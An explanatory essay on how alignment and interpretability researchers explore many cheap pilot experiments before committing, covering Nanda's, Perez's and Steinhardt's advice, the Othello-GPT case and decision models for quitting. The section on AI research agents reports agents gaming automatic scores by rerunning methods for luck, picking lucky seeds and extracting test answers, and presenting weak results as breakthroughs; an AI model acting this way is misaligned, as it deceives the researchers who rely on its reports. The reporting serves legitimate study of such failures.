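# Exploring many directions cheaply before committing to one in empirical alignment research

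## What the advice says and the reasons for it

Empirical alignment research uses experiments on AI models to learn how to make them behave as intended. Researchers study, for example, how to make a model resist prompts written to trick it, or whether the reasoning a model writes out is the reasoning behind its answer. Mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model works through its weights (the numbers fixed in training) and activations (the numbers computed as it runs), has its own methods and guides for beginners. Senior people in both areas give newcomers much the same advice, which is to begin a project with many quick, small experiments and put sustained work into one direction, meaning a line of attack that could become the project's main work, only after it shows promise. Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, Ethan Perez of Anthropic and the machine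 learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt have each written a version of this advice. MAIA's *Week 8*, a session plan from the MIT AI Alignment group, also includes prioritising experiments for information gain among its learning objectives.

A researcher might wonder what chat training changes inside a language model. Developers first train the model to continue text, then train it on conversations so that it answers like an assistant. The researcher has the model from before and after the conversation training, but doesn't yet have a hypothesis to test or know what one would be about.

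### Four stages, and where people get stuck

Nanda, writing in April 2025, splits a project into four stages with different aims. Ideation is choosing the problem, which can mean a long search or accepting a mentor's suggestion. The aim of exploration is to gain information before there is a definite hypothesis. Our researcher would read the two models' answers side by side, vary the prompts and plot whatever looks odd. This would build what Nanda calls surface area, a broad first-hand familiarity with a problem that leads to questions and hypotheses.

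The understanding stage starts once the researcher can write down a hypothesis and has some idea what evidence would count for or against it. In Nanda's chat example, the hypothesis is that the model stores a summary of the user's request at the marker that closes the user's turn. Researchers now try to convince themselves that this is true or false. Nanda adds that most of the work often comes earlier, in noticing that *where* a model keeps information is a question worth asking, and that stating the hypothesis precisely is then easy. In distillation, the last stage, researchers reduce the findings to a few claims with enough evidence to persuade a sceptic, and communicate them. They may have to go back a stage or two if writing up the work reveals problems.

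Nanda thinks beginners get stuck early on because they believe they are in the understanding stage when they are still exploring. They expect to have a clear goal and an obvious next step, and they feel bad when they have neither. This is his impression from supervising more than twenty papers. If he is right, part of the remedy is to change what beginners expect. A researcher with two models and no hypothesis would be in a normal position, and should ask how much they are learning each hour rather than how far the plan has advanced.

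*Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (Perez, 2024) divides the work into three phases. In the exploratory phase, a researcher asks colleagues which problems are important and tractable, skims papers, and prototypes ideas with experiments that take a day or less. In the execution phase, the researcher runs experiments steadily. In the writing phase, the researcher turns the results into a paper, which usually takes two to four weeks or more because writing tends to expose missing experiments.

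Perez says execution takes the vast majority of a project's time, whereas Nanda says that working out what is going on often takes more than half. Much of this difference probably comes from the kind of work each describes. Perez writes about research other than interpretability, where the task is often to get a model to do something. Researchers doing that work have a target from the start, and a good deal of their trial and error can count as execution, whereas the researchers Nanda describes may have to find a target first.

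Steinhardt's scheme is sparer. In Steinhardt's *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* (2018), a researcher is usually in one of two modes: de-risking, or execution. De-risking means finding out cheaply whether a part of a plan can work before doing it in full. Someone who needs a large dataset might download a few thousand examples and read some by hand before building the whole pipeline. Execution then assumes that the plan is feasible and tries to finish it quickly. (Steinhardt also has rules for which part to test first, based on how fast each test yields information.)

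De-risking requires a plan, and the researcher in the chat case doesn't have one yet. Steinhardt concedes that the real goal is often nebulous and that one is asking how interesting a problem one can feasibly solve, but doubts that this changes the principles much. That seems right about the measure of progress, which is information per unit of time in both Steinhardt's essay and Nanda's stages. It seems less right about the daily work, because checking whether a known step will fail is a different activity from looking for something worth explaining.

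### Two scales of choice

"Explore first" can refer to choosing among projects, such as deciding whether to work on chat training at all. It can also refer to choosing among angles within one project, such as deciding whether a chat training project should study how the model represents the user or where it stores the request. The advice tends not to distinguish the two.

Nanda's exploration stage comes after ideation, so strictly it concerns angles on a chosen problem. But he also encourages newcomers to explore different projects. He tells them to start with throwaway projects of one to five days, then work in sprints, which are fixed periods of one or two weeks. At the end of each sprint they decide whether to continue, and by default they switch projects unless the current one is going very well. Perez's exploratory phase covers both projects and angles at once, although he advises junior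 researchers with a senior colleague to take the general topic from that colleague and explore methods.

The interview transcript *How I select alignment research projects* shows the two scales in practice. Perez describes choosing adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to make a model misbehave) from the top down, because the problem mattered. The choice of method was to depend on experiments, and the options were to train the model itself to resist, watch its behaviour with a separate monitor, or use its internal activations. At other times Perez has chosen the topic from the bottom up as well. One small project on situational awareness, here a model's ability to tell whether it is being trained or tested, began when Perez wondered whether models would answer a certain question in an interesting way, and asked them.

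Switching projects wastes more work than switching directions within a project. Suppose our researcher runs a pilot, a first experiment of hours or a few days that tests whether a direction is worth more work, and it fails. Within the same project, the code and the familiarity with the two models carry over to the next pilot. Switching projects throws much of that away, and Perez reckons that getting up to speed on any project takes a fixed amount of work, which is larger for newcomers.

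A pilot can show that a method has some promise, but it is much worse at showing that the topic matters. When Perez circulates a two-page proposal, the most useful comment is often that even complete success would not be important, which no quick plot would have shown. So the objection that quick wins lead people to the wrong problems applies mostly to the choice of project. The same distinction applies to commitment, the decision to put weeks or months into one direction and stop searching for others. A person can settle on a topic on the first day and still spend a month exploring approaches to it.

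### Why explore first

The simplest reason to test many ideas quickly is that most early ideas fail and it is hard to tell in advance which ones will. Perez remarks that the fifth or the twentieth item on a list of reasonable things to try may be the first that works. If each idea has, say, a one in ten chance of working, independently of the rest, a researcher has a 41% chance of at least one success after testing five ideas and an 88% chance after testing twenty. Testing twenty ideas takes four working weeks at a day each, but most of two years at a month each. Assuming independence is optimistic, though. Steinhardt recalls spending months on different approaches to one problem before seeing that they were all failing for the same reason, and in such a case the twentieth attempt adds very little to the chance of success.

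Another reason to explore first is that researchers often don't know the right question at the start, as in the chat case. Newcomers may underestimate this because they learn what research looks like from papers. Miranda (2026), who teaches a research course at Stanford, notes that researchers write papers to communicate a finished result, and that the process behind them looks nothing like the abstract. Miranda's rule, borrowed from Michael Bernstein, also at Stanford, is to identify a project's biggest uncertainty and reduce it first. When a researcher has no question yet, the biggest uncertainty is what to ask, so the rule still applies.

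The remaining reason is specific to work on language models, where some experiments take minutes. Perez notes that a researcher can sometimes answer a question by sending one message to a chatbot from a phone instead of launching a large training run, and estimates that choosing the quickest test can yield ten or more times as much information per unit of time. Perez's work on training models with written feedback began with a day or two of prompting, which suggested that models could use such feedback when it appeared in the prompt. That was enough to justify building a training method around it. Nanda wants a new plot every few minutes when experiments are fast enough.

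This last reason doesn't apply when experiments are slow, and the first reason is then weaker too. Ten working days allow perhaps ten overnight runs or two week-long runs. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success, the chance that at least one of two attempts succeeds is 19%. Running experiments in parallel helps only partly, because the result of one often determines what the next should be. A researcher with slow experiments therefore has more to gain from choosing them well, by reading, calculating, or finding a smaller experiment that can stand in for the large one. Perez advises keeping frequent experiments under about sixteen hours, so that one can run overnight and inform the next day's work. In the interview, Perez says that an experiment loop longer than a day is a red flag, as is needing a month of upfront work before the first result, but that some ideas are good enough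 to justify the time.

Speed also doesn't help when researchers are uncertain about something other than how a model behaves. Perez gives the example of research on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a flaw so that researchers can study it. Which flaw is worth demonstrating is a conceptual question. Perez's collaborator Evan Hubinger spent a week thinking about it, which partly led to the team's work on "sleeper agents", models with hidden behaviour that safety training failed to remove.

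### Does a hypothesis narrow what people see?

The advice rests on the psychological claim that a person who takes up a hypothesis too early will overlook other things in the data. Two biologists, Yanai and Lercher (2020), tested something close to this in *A hypothesis is a liability*. They gave students an invented dataset, described as the body mass index of 1,786 people and the number of steps each took in one day, with men and women in separate files. One group received three hypotheses: that men and women differed in average steps, that steps and body mass index were negatively correlated in women, and that they were positively correlated in men. These students were also asked to report anything else they could conclude. The other group was asked only what they concluded from the dataset. Anyone who plotted steps against body mass index would see a picture of a waving gorilla.

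Yanai and Lercher report that students without a hypothesis were almost five times more likely to find the gorilla (odds ratio 4.8, P = 0.034, 33 students). The effect looks smaller in the raw counts, which Wagenmakers and Gronau give in *Redefine Statistical Significance XIX*. The gorilla was found by 9 of the 14 students with the open question (64%) and 5 of the 19 with hypotheses (26%). Students without a hypothesis were therefore about two and a half times as likely to find it, because the figure near five is a ratio of odds rather than probabilities.

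The result is also fragile. The reported P value matches a one-sided test on these counts, and it would have risen to about 0.065 if one more student in the hypothesis group had found the gorilla. The psychologists Wagenmakers and Gronau reanalysed the data with Bayes factors, which measure how much better one hypothesis predicts the data than another. The data were about six times more likely if hypotheses hinder discovery than if they make no difference, but only three times more likely if the alternative allows an effect in either direction. A factor of six would raise a reader's probability for the effect from 50% to 86%. Wagenmakers and Gronau think the effect is plausible, but they call the evidence modest and would like a larger experiment.

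Yanai and Lercher also used the same data to test whether students with hypotheses were more likely to skip the exercise or give up early. They seemed to be, but the difference was not significant (odds ratio 2.15, P = 0.21, 44 students). The hypothesis group also had three extra tasks, none of which required a plot, so the result may reflect the additional work as much as the influence of a hypothesis. *What the Neuroscience and Psychology of Magic Reveal about Misinformation* describes a related study by Boger and colleagues in which people searched plots for particular symbols while other symbols sometimes formed the outline of a dinosaur, and 93% noticed nothing unusual. This result is ambiguous in the same way, because the participants were following an instruction and had no theory of their own to defend.

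The published criticism addressed the concept more than the statistics. In *The data-hypothesis relationship*, Felin, Koenderink and colleagues (2021) argue that nobody explores data without a hypothesis, because anyone looking at data already has some expectation of what might matter. They also deny that the gorilla resembles a discovery, since everyone recognises a gorilla at once, which is hardly true of a new scientific fact. They consider a gorilla in health data about as relevant as a gorilla-shaped cloud is to a meteorologist. In their view, the experimenters, like magicians, directed attention away from what they had hidden.

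Yanai and Lercher reply in *The data-hypothesis conversation* that the distraction was deliberate, because they wanted to know whether hypotheses distract. They used the gorilla only to detect whether a student had plotted the data, which is how analysts notice clusters and outliers. They accept that exploration needs background knowledge, but reserve the word "hypothesis" for an idea that someone sets out to test. Their defense of the design is good, but it narrows the finding to something like "students who are given specific questions are less likely to plot the data".

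Yanai and Lercher then cited a heart current that its discoverers had called "funny" as a surprise that came from the data, outside any hypothesis under test. Denis Noble, one of the critics, had worked on this current. In *Data bias* (2021), Felin, Koenderink and colleagues replied that the current seemed strange only in light of a 1975 model of heart rhythm.

Both sides can be right about this, and Nanda's version of the advice holds either way. He recommends guessing constantly, running a quick experiment on each guess and then rethinking, while keeping most of one's belief on "something I haven't thought of yet". On this view, the danger is in holding on to the first hypothesis, so the researcher with the two chat models would form a dozen small ones in a week.

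## How to run the exploration stage

A researcher comparing a model before and after chat training can begin with a list. To generate new ideas, Nanda suggests opening a blank document, spending at least an hour writing down at least twenty ideas, and judging them later. To find the next step on a problem he has already chosen, he sets a five-minute timer and writes down whatever he is curious about. The researcher's list might include questions such as whether the chat model represents who the user is, whether it stores a summary of the request somewhere, and whether the model before chat training would already answer like an assistant if the prompt looked like a transcript.

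Each entry needs the smallest pilot that could change the researcher's mind about it. For the transcript question, reading ten messages would be enough. The question about users might take an afternoon and require training a probe, a small classifier that predicts some property, such as the user's age, from the model's activations. The researcher runs the quick pilots first, logs each result as it arrives, and after a day or so reads the log to decide which directions deserve a second pilot. By then the list will probably have changed, because pilots raise new questions.

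### Information per hour

Nanda (2025), in *How I Think About My Research Process*, measures progress in exploration by information per unit time. He gives no formula for this, but information theory has one for simple cases. If an experiment settles a yes-or-no question and the probability of a yes is p, it yields −p log₂ p − (1−p) log₂(1−p) bits on average. That is 1 bit when both answers are equally likely and about 0.29 bits when the researcher is 95% sure of the answer. If the first experiment takes eight hours and the second takes ten minutes, the first yields 0.125 bits an hour and the second about 1.7, so a quick test can be worth running even when its result is fairly predictable.

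The formula counts every question as equally worth answering, and it requires a list of possible outcomes, which an explorer usually lacks. Nanda's cruder working version is to change something if you haven't learned anything recently.

In September 2025 he gave beginners specific numbers for this. Before any experiment of more than 30 minutes, they should brainstorm alternatives that might teach them the same thing faster. After two hours without learning anything, they should change approach. After two or three dead ends, they can pick another problem. For people who have moved on to larger projects, five hours without learning something new is a reason to try a different approach, and two days is a reason to consider dropping the direction.

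These are one supervisor's rules of thumb, and nobody seems to have tested them against other numbers. Taken literally, the beginner's limits allow someone to leave a problem after less than a day, and one difficult bug could take up all of that time. A researcher whose runs finish overnight can apply a two-hour limit only to the work done between runs, not to the results.

The strict limits make more sense for the throwaway projects of one to five days that Nanda has in mind. He suggests spending two to four weeks on these before attempting anything larger. A beginner might replicate a known result, such as the finding that a single direction in a model's activations controls whether it refuses requests, and then extend it to another model. Or they might take a model trained to keep a secret word and try every available method of finding the word. Nanda advises against projects that need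 a lot of computing power. He also recommends spending at least an hour after each project reviewing what worked, what didn't and what to do differently, since the point is to practise.

He recommends keeping a research log of everything and a separate highlights document with only the most interesting results, which makes connections between those results easier to spot. Perez keeps a similar log, opening a document when the experiments start and adding plots and observations as they come in. According to *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*, a researcher who shows results should also propose next steps in order of priority, because the person closest to the data usually has the best idea of what to try.

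### Perez's order of cheapness

Perez gives a fixed order of steps for trying an idea when the goal is to get a model to do something, and wants a very strong reason for skipping one. The first step is to send 10 to 100 messages to various models in an ordinary chat window, rewriting the prompt to prevent the mistakes that turn up. Sometimes the model then does what the researcher wants, and nobody needs to train anything. If a behaviour never appears, the number of tries limits how common it can be. After 10 independent tries with similar prompts, its true rate could still be as high as 26% (at 95% confidence). After 100 tries, the bound is about 3%.

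The researcher next adds examples to the prompt, which is known as few-shot prompting. They start by writing one to ten ideal answers by hand, then find a source of labelled data and add as many examples as the model can take. If performance jumps, the model had the ability and the instructions were the problem. If dozens of good examples don't change performance, a misunderstood instruction is a much less likely explanation.

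The fourth step is best-of-N sampling, in which the model produces N answers and a scorer, usually another model, picks the best. Perez considers 8 samples all right and 100 great. A model that gives a good answer only 2% of the time has an 87% chance of producing at least one in 100 samples, so this step can reveal an ability that single answers usually don't show. It also tests the scorer. If the top-scoring answers are bad, training the model to maximize that score will probably produce more of them.

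Perez turns to training only after that. Supervised fine-tuning continues the model's training on examples of the desired output, and can show whether the examples contain a pattern the model can learn. One early check is whether the loss on unseen examples falls below chance, which is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, for a choice between two answers. A failure at this step doesn't prove that the pattern is missing, since a badly chosen learning rate can also cause it. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for outputs that score well, is the last resort because it takes longer, needs more computing power and more complicated code, and can fail for more reasons.

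The order works because an early success makes the later steps unnecessary, at least for a pilot. An early failure is weaker evidence, since training can produce behaviour that no prompt brings out. The order also works badly when the question is about training itself, such as whether a certain reward teaches a model to cheat. A prompt can't substitute for that training, though training a small model might.

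Perez also saves time by cutting test sets to 1,000 examples, or even 300. With 300 examples, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 2.9 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a 15-point effect but not a 3-point one, so a researcher should decide before the pilot how large an effect would be interesting.

### Twenty hours with Othello-GPT

Nanda's best-documented exploration is a 2023 project on a model that plays the board game Othello. Players trap lines of enemy pieces between two of their own, and the trapped pieces change colour. Kenneth Li and colleagues had trained the model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in random legal games without showing it the board. They found they could recover the board from its activations, but apparently not in a simple way. A linear probe, which uses a fixed direction in the activations for each possible state of a square,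 got 20.4% of squares wrong, while a probe with an extra non-linear layer got 1.7% wrong.

This mattered because much of interpretability assumes that models store features as directions. In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda recalls that informed people disagreed about the explanation. Chris Olah, a pioneer of the field, had predicted an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-authored the original Othello-GPT paper, thought the representation was truly non-linear.

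Nanda gave himself a weekend. He spent up to an hour playing Othello against a program. Loading the data and building plotting tools took about four hours, which he later thought was excessive. His only definite idea was to reverse-engineer the non-linear probe, but that looked painful, so he measured whatever was easy to measure instead.

He started by measuring how much each layer of the model directly raised or lowered the scores of possible moves, and a few late layers stood out. He also broke the attention layers (the parts that draw on earlier moves) into smaller units and looked at which moves each unit drew on, but learned little from either. He didn't notice that the first hint of the answer was there, in the units that used only every second move.

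He then tried activation patching, in which a researcher runs a model on two nearly identical inputs and copies activations from one run into the other to see which ones change the output. He wanted two games with similar boards but couldn't think of a principled way to get them, so he took an arbitrary game, kept the first 30 moves and changed the last one. This turned a square called C0 from a legal next move into an illegal one. Patching whole layers narrowed the search, and he found about ten neurons with a large direct effect on the score for C0. After looking at neurons more generally, he patched single neurons, testing only those whose activations differed most between the two games because testing all 16,000 would have been too slow. Patching just neuron 1393 in layer 5 (L5N1393) recovered 75% of the difference in output.

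Nanda then focused on this neuron and averaged the boards from the 30 moves, out of about 3,000, on which it was most active. The pattern became clear only when he swapped the colours on alternate moves. The neuron responded to an opponent's piece on D1 and the current player's own piece on E2. Those squares lie on a diagonal with C0, so this arrangement makes C0 a legal move if it is empty.

The linear probe may have failed because it was trained to classify pieces as black or white. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both sides, and its activations record whether a piece is "mine" or "theirs" from the perspective of the player about to move. A direction that means black on one move therefore means white on the next, so a probe fitted to all moves at once finds no consistent direction for color.

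Nanda trained linear probes straight away, against his instinct to check more neurons first. He trained one for odd moves and one for even, though he had never trained a probe before and guessed both the layer and the settings. The probes were almost perfectly accurate. He then reversed one square's coordinate in the activations, and the model chose moves that were legal on the altered board. Nanda considers this intervention the weakest part of the work, because it needed some tuning and he looked only at individual cases.

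One of the lessons he drew was "depth over breadth". He thinks newcomers avoid questions that feel too small, such as what a single neuron does, but here a question about one neuron in one altered game led to a general fact about the model. This depth was compatible with exploring widely, because the detailed investigation took hours rather than weeks and followed half a dozen quick attempts that had mostly been unproductive. Some pilots can be narrow, and a narrow question often takes less work because it is clear what would answer it.

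The story is harder to reconcile with Nanda's later warning against zooming in on a random anomaly, since L5N1393 could easily have been one. Its large measured effect counted in its favour. So did the fact that nearly every hour spent on it changed what he believed, though he couldn't have known in advance that this would happen.

Nanda says he doesn't know whether working this fast is good advice, especially for beginners. He had years of intuition and software he had written himself. He thinks he was lucky, and he warns against generalising from one example. The problem was also unusually well suited to fast work, with a small model, public weights and a board whose true state anyone can compute. A weekend that produced nothing would also have been less likely to become a case study.

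### Ways of getting stuck

People with academic habits often spend months reading before they write any code. Nanda recommends spending at most one month learning the basics, and Perez thinks reading is usually worth less than running one's own experiments, except at the start of a project or when a closely related paper appears. Perfectionism is harder to notice in oneself because it resembles rigour. It shows when a researcher delays an experiment to find the best version of it, though a crude one would take ten minutes, as Nanda did when looking for a principled pair of games.

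The two remaining failures are getting stuck in a rabbit hole and flitting between ideas. Someone in a rabbit hole keeps producing results about one oddity without learning anything that matters to the problem. Nanda suggests setting a timer for every hour or two as a reminder to step back. Someone who flits between ideas never gets far enough to learn how to become unstuck. In *My Research Process*, Nanda tells researchers to be ruthless about dropping weak directions, but warns that those who switch all the time will learn nothing. Keeping a log helps researchers tell which problem they have. Twenty entries on the same neuron with no change of opinion suggest a rabbit hole, while first experiments on twenty different ideas with no follow-up suggest flitting.

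### When agents run the pilots

By 2026, researchers could hand much of this work to AI agents, which are language models that write code and run experiments on their own for hours or days. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's labels. An automatic score measured how much of the performance gap between training on weak labels and training on correct ones each method recovered. Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

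Some intermediate results support the usual advice. In development runs, agents with a fixed workflow rushed from plan to full training, while agents without one designed small tests of an idea's premise and ran full training only if the premise held. Agents given different starting directions also did much better than agents given none, whose ideas soon converged. But the directions had to be loose. A long list of specific ideas written in advance performed much worse because many that sounded principled didn't work.

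Even on problems with an automatic score, the evidence that variety speeds up discovery is mixed. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents looked for training methods to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The variety of methods didn't correlate with progress, and giving five agents different human ideas to start from didn't help. These agents all began from a shared survey of the literature and each got one specific idea, which may explain some of the disagreement.

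Both studies make the cost of an attempt clear. Chen and colleagues estimate that an agent costs about $4 an hour in model fees, while they paid human researchers $150 an hour. Running five agents for the full 48 hours would cost $960, and a search produced roughly 150 scored methods, so each attempt cost around $6, excluding GPUs. Paying a researcher to spend an hour checking one attempt would cost about 25 times as much. Checking all 1,601 methods the agents produced, at an hour each, would take one person 40 working weeks.

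Some of that checking is necessary. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%) as cheating, mostly agents rerunning an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score. Wen and colleagues caught agents selecting lucky random seeds and extracting test answers through the scoring system, which none of the researchers had predicted. When they tried one of the best methods on a production model, the gain was within the noise. They now see evaluation design as the main bottleneck. Chen and colleagues made checking somewhat easier by requiring each agent to write a short paper about its method before training, with the text frozen before any results came in.

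*You and Your Research Agent*, an account by the interpretability company Goodfire of its own practice, also identifies human checking as the main bottleneck. Goodfire's agents tended to present weak results as meaningful or mistake bugs for breakthroughs. The company calls the resulting backlog "shallow" debt because unreviewed experiments, unlike unreviewed software, don't stop people from doing related work. That holds only while nobody acts on the results. In exploration, each result helps researchers choose the next pilot, so an unchecked mistake can misdirect a week of work.

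Errors are harder to catch when there is no automatic score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis et al., 2026) considers a programme in which people delegate a growing share of alignment research to agents, and argues that flawed human judgement could let the agents' mistakes through. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested agents on this kind of work by giving an agent the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each. Researchers who wrote the original papers were asked to grade the results.

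In a study by Kirgis and colleagues, AI agents handled all the engineering and proposed hypotheses much like the researchers' own early ones, but they explored badly, even though the researchers had told them to spend a minimum time exploring. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other rejected six approaches in fourteen hours, each on small or artificial datasets, and spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that nothing would work. Both started with their most ambitious idea and rejected ideas too quickly, which left them with their weakest. A rerun of one project with a different model and different software had similar faults. The study covered only two questions, and its graders knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat it with stronger models.

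People can make the agents' mistake too. If a pilot is too small to detect the effect, researchers will reject good directions as readily as bad ones, and running more such pilots only makes them do this faster. Finding the mistake took days of work from experts who had already spent months on the same question, which is why the study covered only two papers.

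## Deciding when to go deep and when to give up

After a week of pilots, the researcher with the two chat models might have logged ten results, of which most show nothing, a couple are interesting and one looks like a discovery. They then have to decide whether any of these directions is worth a month of work and, if none is, whether to run more pilots or drop the problem.

### Signs that a direction is ready

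Nanda considers a researcher ready to leave the exploration stage once they have a written hypothesis and some idea of what evidence would decide it. "Chat training changes how the model thinks about users" is too vague, because almost any difference between the model before and after chat training would fit it. A specific enough hypothesis would be "A linear probe can read the user's age from the model's activations after chat training but not before", because running the same probe on both versions would give strong evidence for or against it.

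Nanda also warns against moving from exploring to testing at the first plausible hypothesis. He would first look for results that the hypothesis doesn't explain, and for other hypotheses that fit equally well, such as that the older users in the dataset wrote longer messages. Researchers testing a hypothesis often find that they posed it badly, or get a strange result, and go back to exploring for a while.

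A testable hypothesis may still not be worth a month of work. To find out whether other people think it matters, Perez writes up about a day's experiments and the motivation for them, shares the document, and uses the comments to help decide whether to continue. A few results make the discussion more concrete. For example, Perez finds it hard to say in the abstract whether tests of situational awareness are an important direction, because much of their value depends on the details.

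Perez thinks projects often get stuck making some progress, but not fast enough. No result clearly shows that the idea works, yet there is always something else to try. Perez asks what the best alternative project is and whether it looks more promising, rather than whether more work on the current project would be useful, since it nearly always would be. This comparison also makes it emotionally easier to leave, because the researcher is moving to something more exciting and doesn't have to declare the old project a failure.

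Perez's own example began as a side project, taking about a fifth of the working week, to test whether models would say they wanted power or had other undesirable traits. Perez wrote some test questions by hand and sent them to Surge, a company whose workers wrote many more. Each round took about a week, and writing good questions proved harder than expected. Meanwhile, Perez's main project was producing some results. One Friday, Perez told collaborators that language models should be able to write these evaluations, and spent the weekend prompting them to do it. By the end of it, Perez had a batch of working evaluations and a way to make hundreds, and then dropped the main project without much deliberation.

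The main project was still making progress, so a rule of dropping only stalled projects would have kept it going. It was dropped because a weekend's prototype had made the alternative look much better. Something similar happened when Perez, then an intern at DeepMind, was searching large collections of Google queries for questions that people couldn't easily answer. A colleague suggested generating the questions with a language model and sent some good ones right after the meeting. The project changed direction that week and eventually led to a paper on using language models to find failures in other language models.

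Junior researchers can't easily keep a second project on the side. Perez estimates that a first-time researcher who spends 20 hours a week on a project contributes close to nothing, because keeping up with the project takes all of that time. One who spends 30 hours contributes about ten hours of useful work. Perez suggests that they work on one project and learn about alternatives by talking to people. If an alternative looks good enough on paper, they can pause the current project and spend a week de-risking the new one.

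Working in sprints schedules this comparison in advance. Nanda's two-hour limit applies to a single approach, whereas the end of a sprint is the time to reconsider the whole project. Because switching is the default, a researcher needs a reason to continue. This default is more useful for researchers who have become attached to their first ambitious idea than for those who already switch ideas often.

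### Which part to test first

A direction that looks worth pursuing usually has several parts that must all succeed. For example, to show that the chat model uses a stored estimate of the user's age, the researcher needs suitable conversations, a working probe, and an intervention on the activations that changes the model's answers. Steinhardt used to do the easy parts first, then hit a fundamental obstacle in the hard part and have to throw the plan away.

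Steinhardt's *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process* recommends starting with the part of a project that has the highest failure rate. If a part has a chance of success p and takes time T, and a failure is equally likely to show up at any moment during the work, this rate is −ln(p)/T. The rate is higher for parts that are riskier or quicker to test. Suppose an easy part has a 90% chance of success and takes 30 minutes, while a hard part has a 40% chance and takes four hours. Commoncog's *A Better Way To Allocate Your Career Time*, which retells Steinhardt's essay for a business audience, calculates rates of 0.21 per hour for the easy part and 0.23 for the hard one. The hard part should therefore go first, by a small margin.

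Steinhardt's other method assumes that a failure shows up only at the end of a part, and compares the expected time saved by each order. Starting with the easy part saves 240 minutes if that part fails, which has a 10% chance of happening, so the expected saving is 24 minutes. Starting with the hard part saves 30 minutes with a 60% chance, or 18 minutes on average, so the easy part should now go first. The hard part went first when failure could come at any moment because a risky part then often ends early. Under that assumption, the hard part would take about 157 minutes on average instead of 240.

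Steinhardt says the time-saved method quickly becomes intractable because K parts can be ordered in K! ways. But if the parts are independent, ranking them by (1 − p)/T gives the best order for any number of parts. In this example, the scores are 0.2 per hour for the easy part and 0.15 for the hard one.

The order makes little difference here. If failures show up only at the end, the project takes an average of 246 minutes with the easy part first and 252 with the hard part first. If they can show up at any time, the averages are about 170 and 169 minutes. Learning about a failure sooner matters far more. If a 20-minute check could reliably reveal whether the hard part would fail, running it first would cut the average from 246 minutes to 118. This is why Steinhardt emphasizes de-risking more than sorting.

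The order matters more when the parts differ more. Steinhardt compares a 12-hour task that has a 90% chance of success with a two-hour task that has a 65% chance. Starting with the short task saves 4.2 hours on average, while starting with the long one saves 0.2. Steinhardt admits that such numbers are made up and sorts probabilities into rough buckets. Even after practice, Steinhardt's time estimates are off by about 30% on average, so rates of 0.21 and 0.23 are too close to rank.

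Both methods also assume that failures are visible, but a probe that doesn't work today might work next week. *Moonshots, Monkeys, and Pedestals* (Smirnov, Tsetlin and Zorc, 2026, preliminary draft) models projects in which each part may be impossible and the only evidence of this is that success hasn't come yet. It starts from advice by Astro Teller of Google X that a team that needs a monkey that recites Shakespeare and a pedestal for it to stand on should train the monkey first, because the pedestal is worthless without the monkey.

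This is right if the pedestal is certain to work. Smirnov and colleagues show that the pedestal should come first if there is any doubt about it and it is fast enough to build. When the reward is very large compared with the effort required, the best part to start with is the one that would succeed fastest if it is possible at all. The chance that it is possible matters only for breaking ties. The researcher would almost never give up early, so either order has nearly the same chance of eventual success, and starting with the faster part settles the doubt with less effort. For an alignment project, this could mean spending a day checking a dataset before a month-long training run, even if the training run is much more likely to fail.

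In the main version of their model, it is also best to stay on one part until it succeeds or the whole project no longer looks worthwhile. A researcher who can't get the probe to work shouldn't switch to improving the dataset, because every week without a working probe makes the project less promising, and a better dataset will be no use if the probe never works.

Most directions in the exploration stage are alternatives, where one success is enough, so they need a different ranking. If their successes would be worth about the same, the researcher should rank them by p/T, the chance of success per unit of time. A direction with a 20% chance in one day scores 0.2, and one with a 50% chance in five days scores 0.1. Trying the one-day direction first takes 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5 days on average until the researcher succeeds or has tried both, while the other order takes 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 days. So a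 quick task that is almost certain to succeed should come first among alternatives, but it can usually wait if it is one of several necessary parts.

### What two empty weeks mean

Suppose a direction has a 50% chance of being valid, meaning that it can work at all, and that a valid direction produces one success per week on average. After two weeks without a success, the chance that it is valid has dropped to 12%. But if the problem is harder and a valid direction succeeds at only a fifth of that rate, the chance is still 40%. The general formula for an initial chance v, a success rate r and t empty weeks is

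v·e^(−rt) / (v·e^(−rt) + 1 − v).

The researcher can't tell from the weeks without success alone which of these situations they are in. A researcher who always quit after an unsuccessful two-week sprint would abandon 14% of valid directions on the easier problem and 67% on the harder one.

A high chance of being valid isn't enough to justify more work, however. After the two empty weeks, the expected number of successes per week is about 0.12 on the easier problem and 0.08 on the harder one. Under Smirnov and colleagues' stopping rule, a researcher with one part left to finish should continue while the chance that the part is possible, multiplied by its success rate and the value of success, exceeds the value of the time.

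If success is worth twenty times as much as a week of the researcher's time, this rule allows 2.9 weeks on the easier problem and 5.5 weeks on the harder one. If a good alternative makes that time twice as valuable, the limit on the easier problem falls to 2.2 weeks, and the harder problem isn't worth starting. This is a numerical version of Perez's advice to compare a project with its best alternative. The inputs are guesses, but the results show how much the right time to quit depends on what else the researcher could be doing.

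*Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) studies a researcher who can work on existing approaches to a problem or spend resources to come up with a new one. If the researcher knows how hard the problem is, the best policy is to give each approach the same amount of effort and never return to it. If the difficulty is unknown, the best policy is to return to abandoned approaches and put more effort into the existing ones before starting each new one.

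Failures on one approach are also evidence about how hard the problem is. Suppose the researcher from the earlier example thinks the easier and harder versions of the problem are equally likely. After two weeks without success on one direction, the chance that it is valid is 29%. After two more weeks without success on a second direction, the chance that the first is valid rises to 31%, because the problem now looks harder, so the first failure is weaker evidence against that direction. The researcher should still become more pessimistic about quick success. The expected rate for a completely new direction falls from 0.26 to 0.23 successes a week, while the rate for the first direction barely changes, from 0.096 to 0.093. Since a new direction also takes effort to find, returning to the old one can become the better choice.

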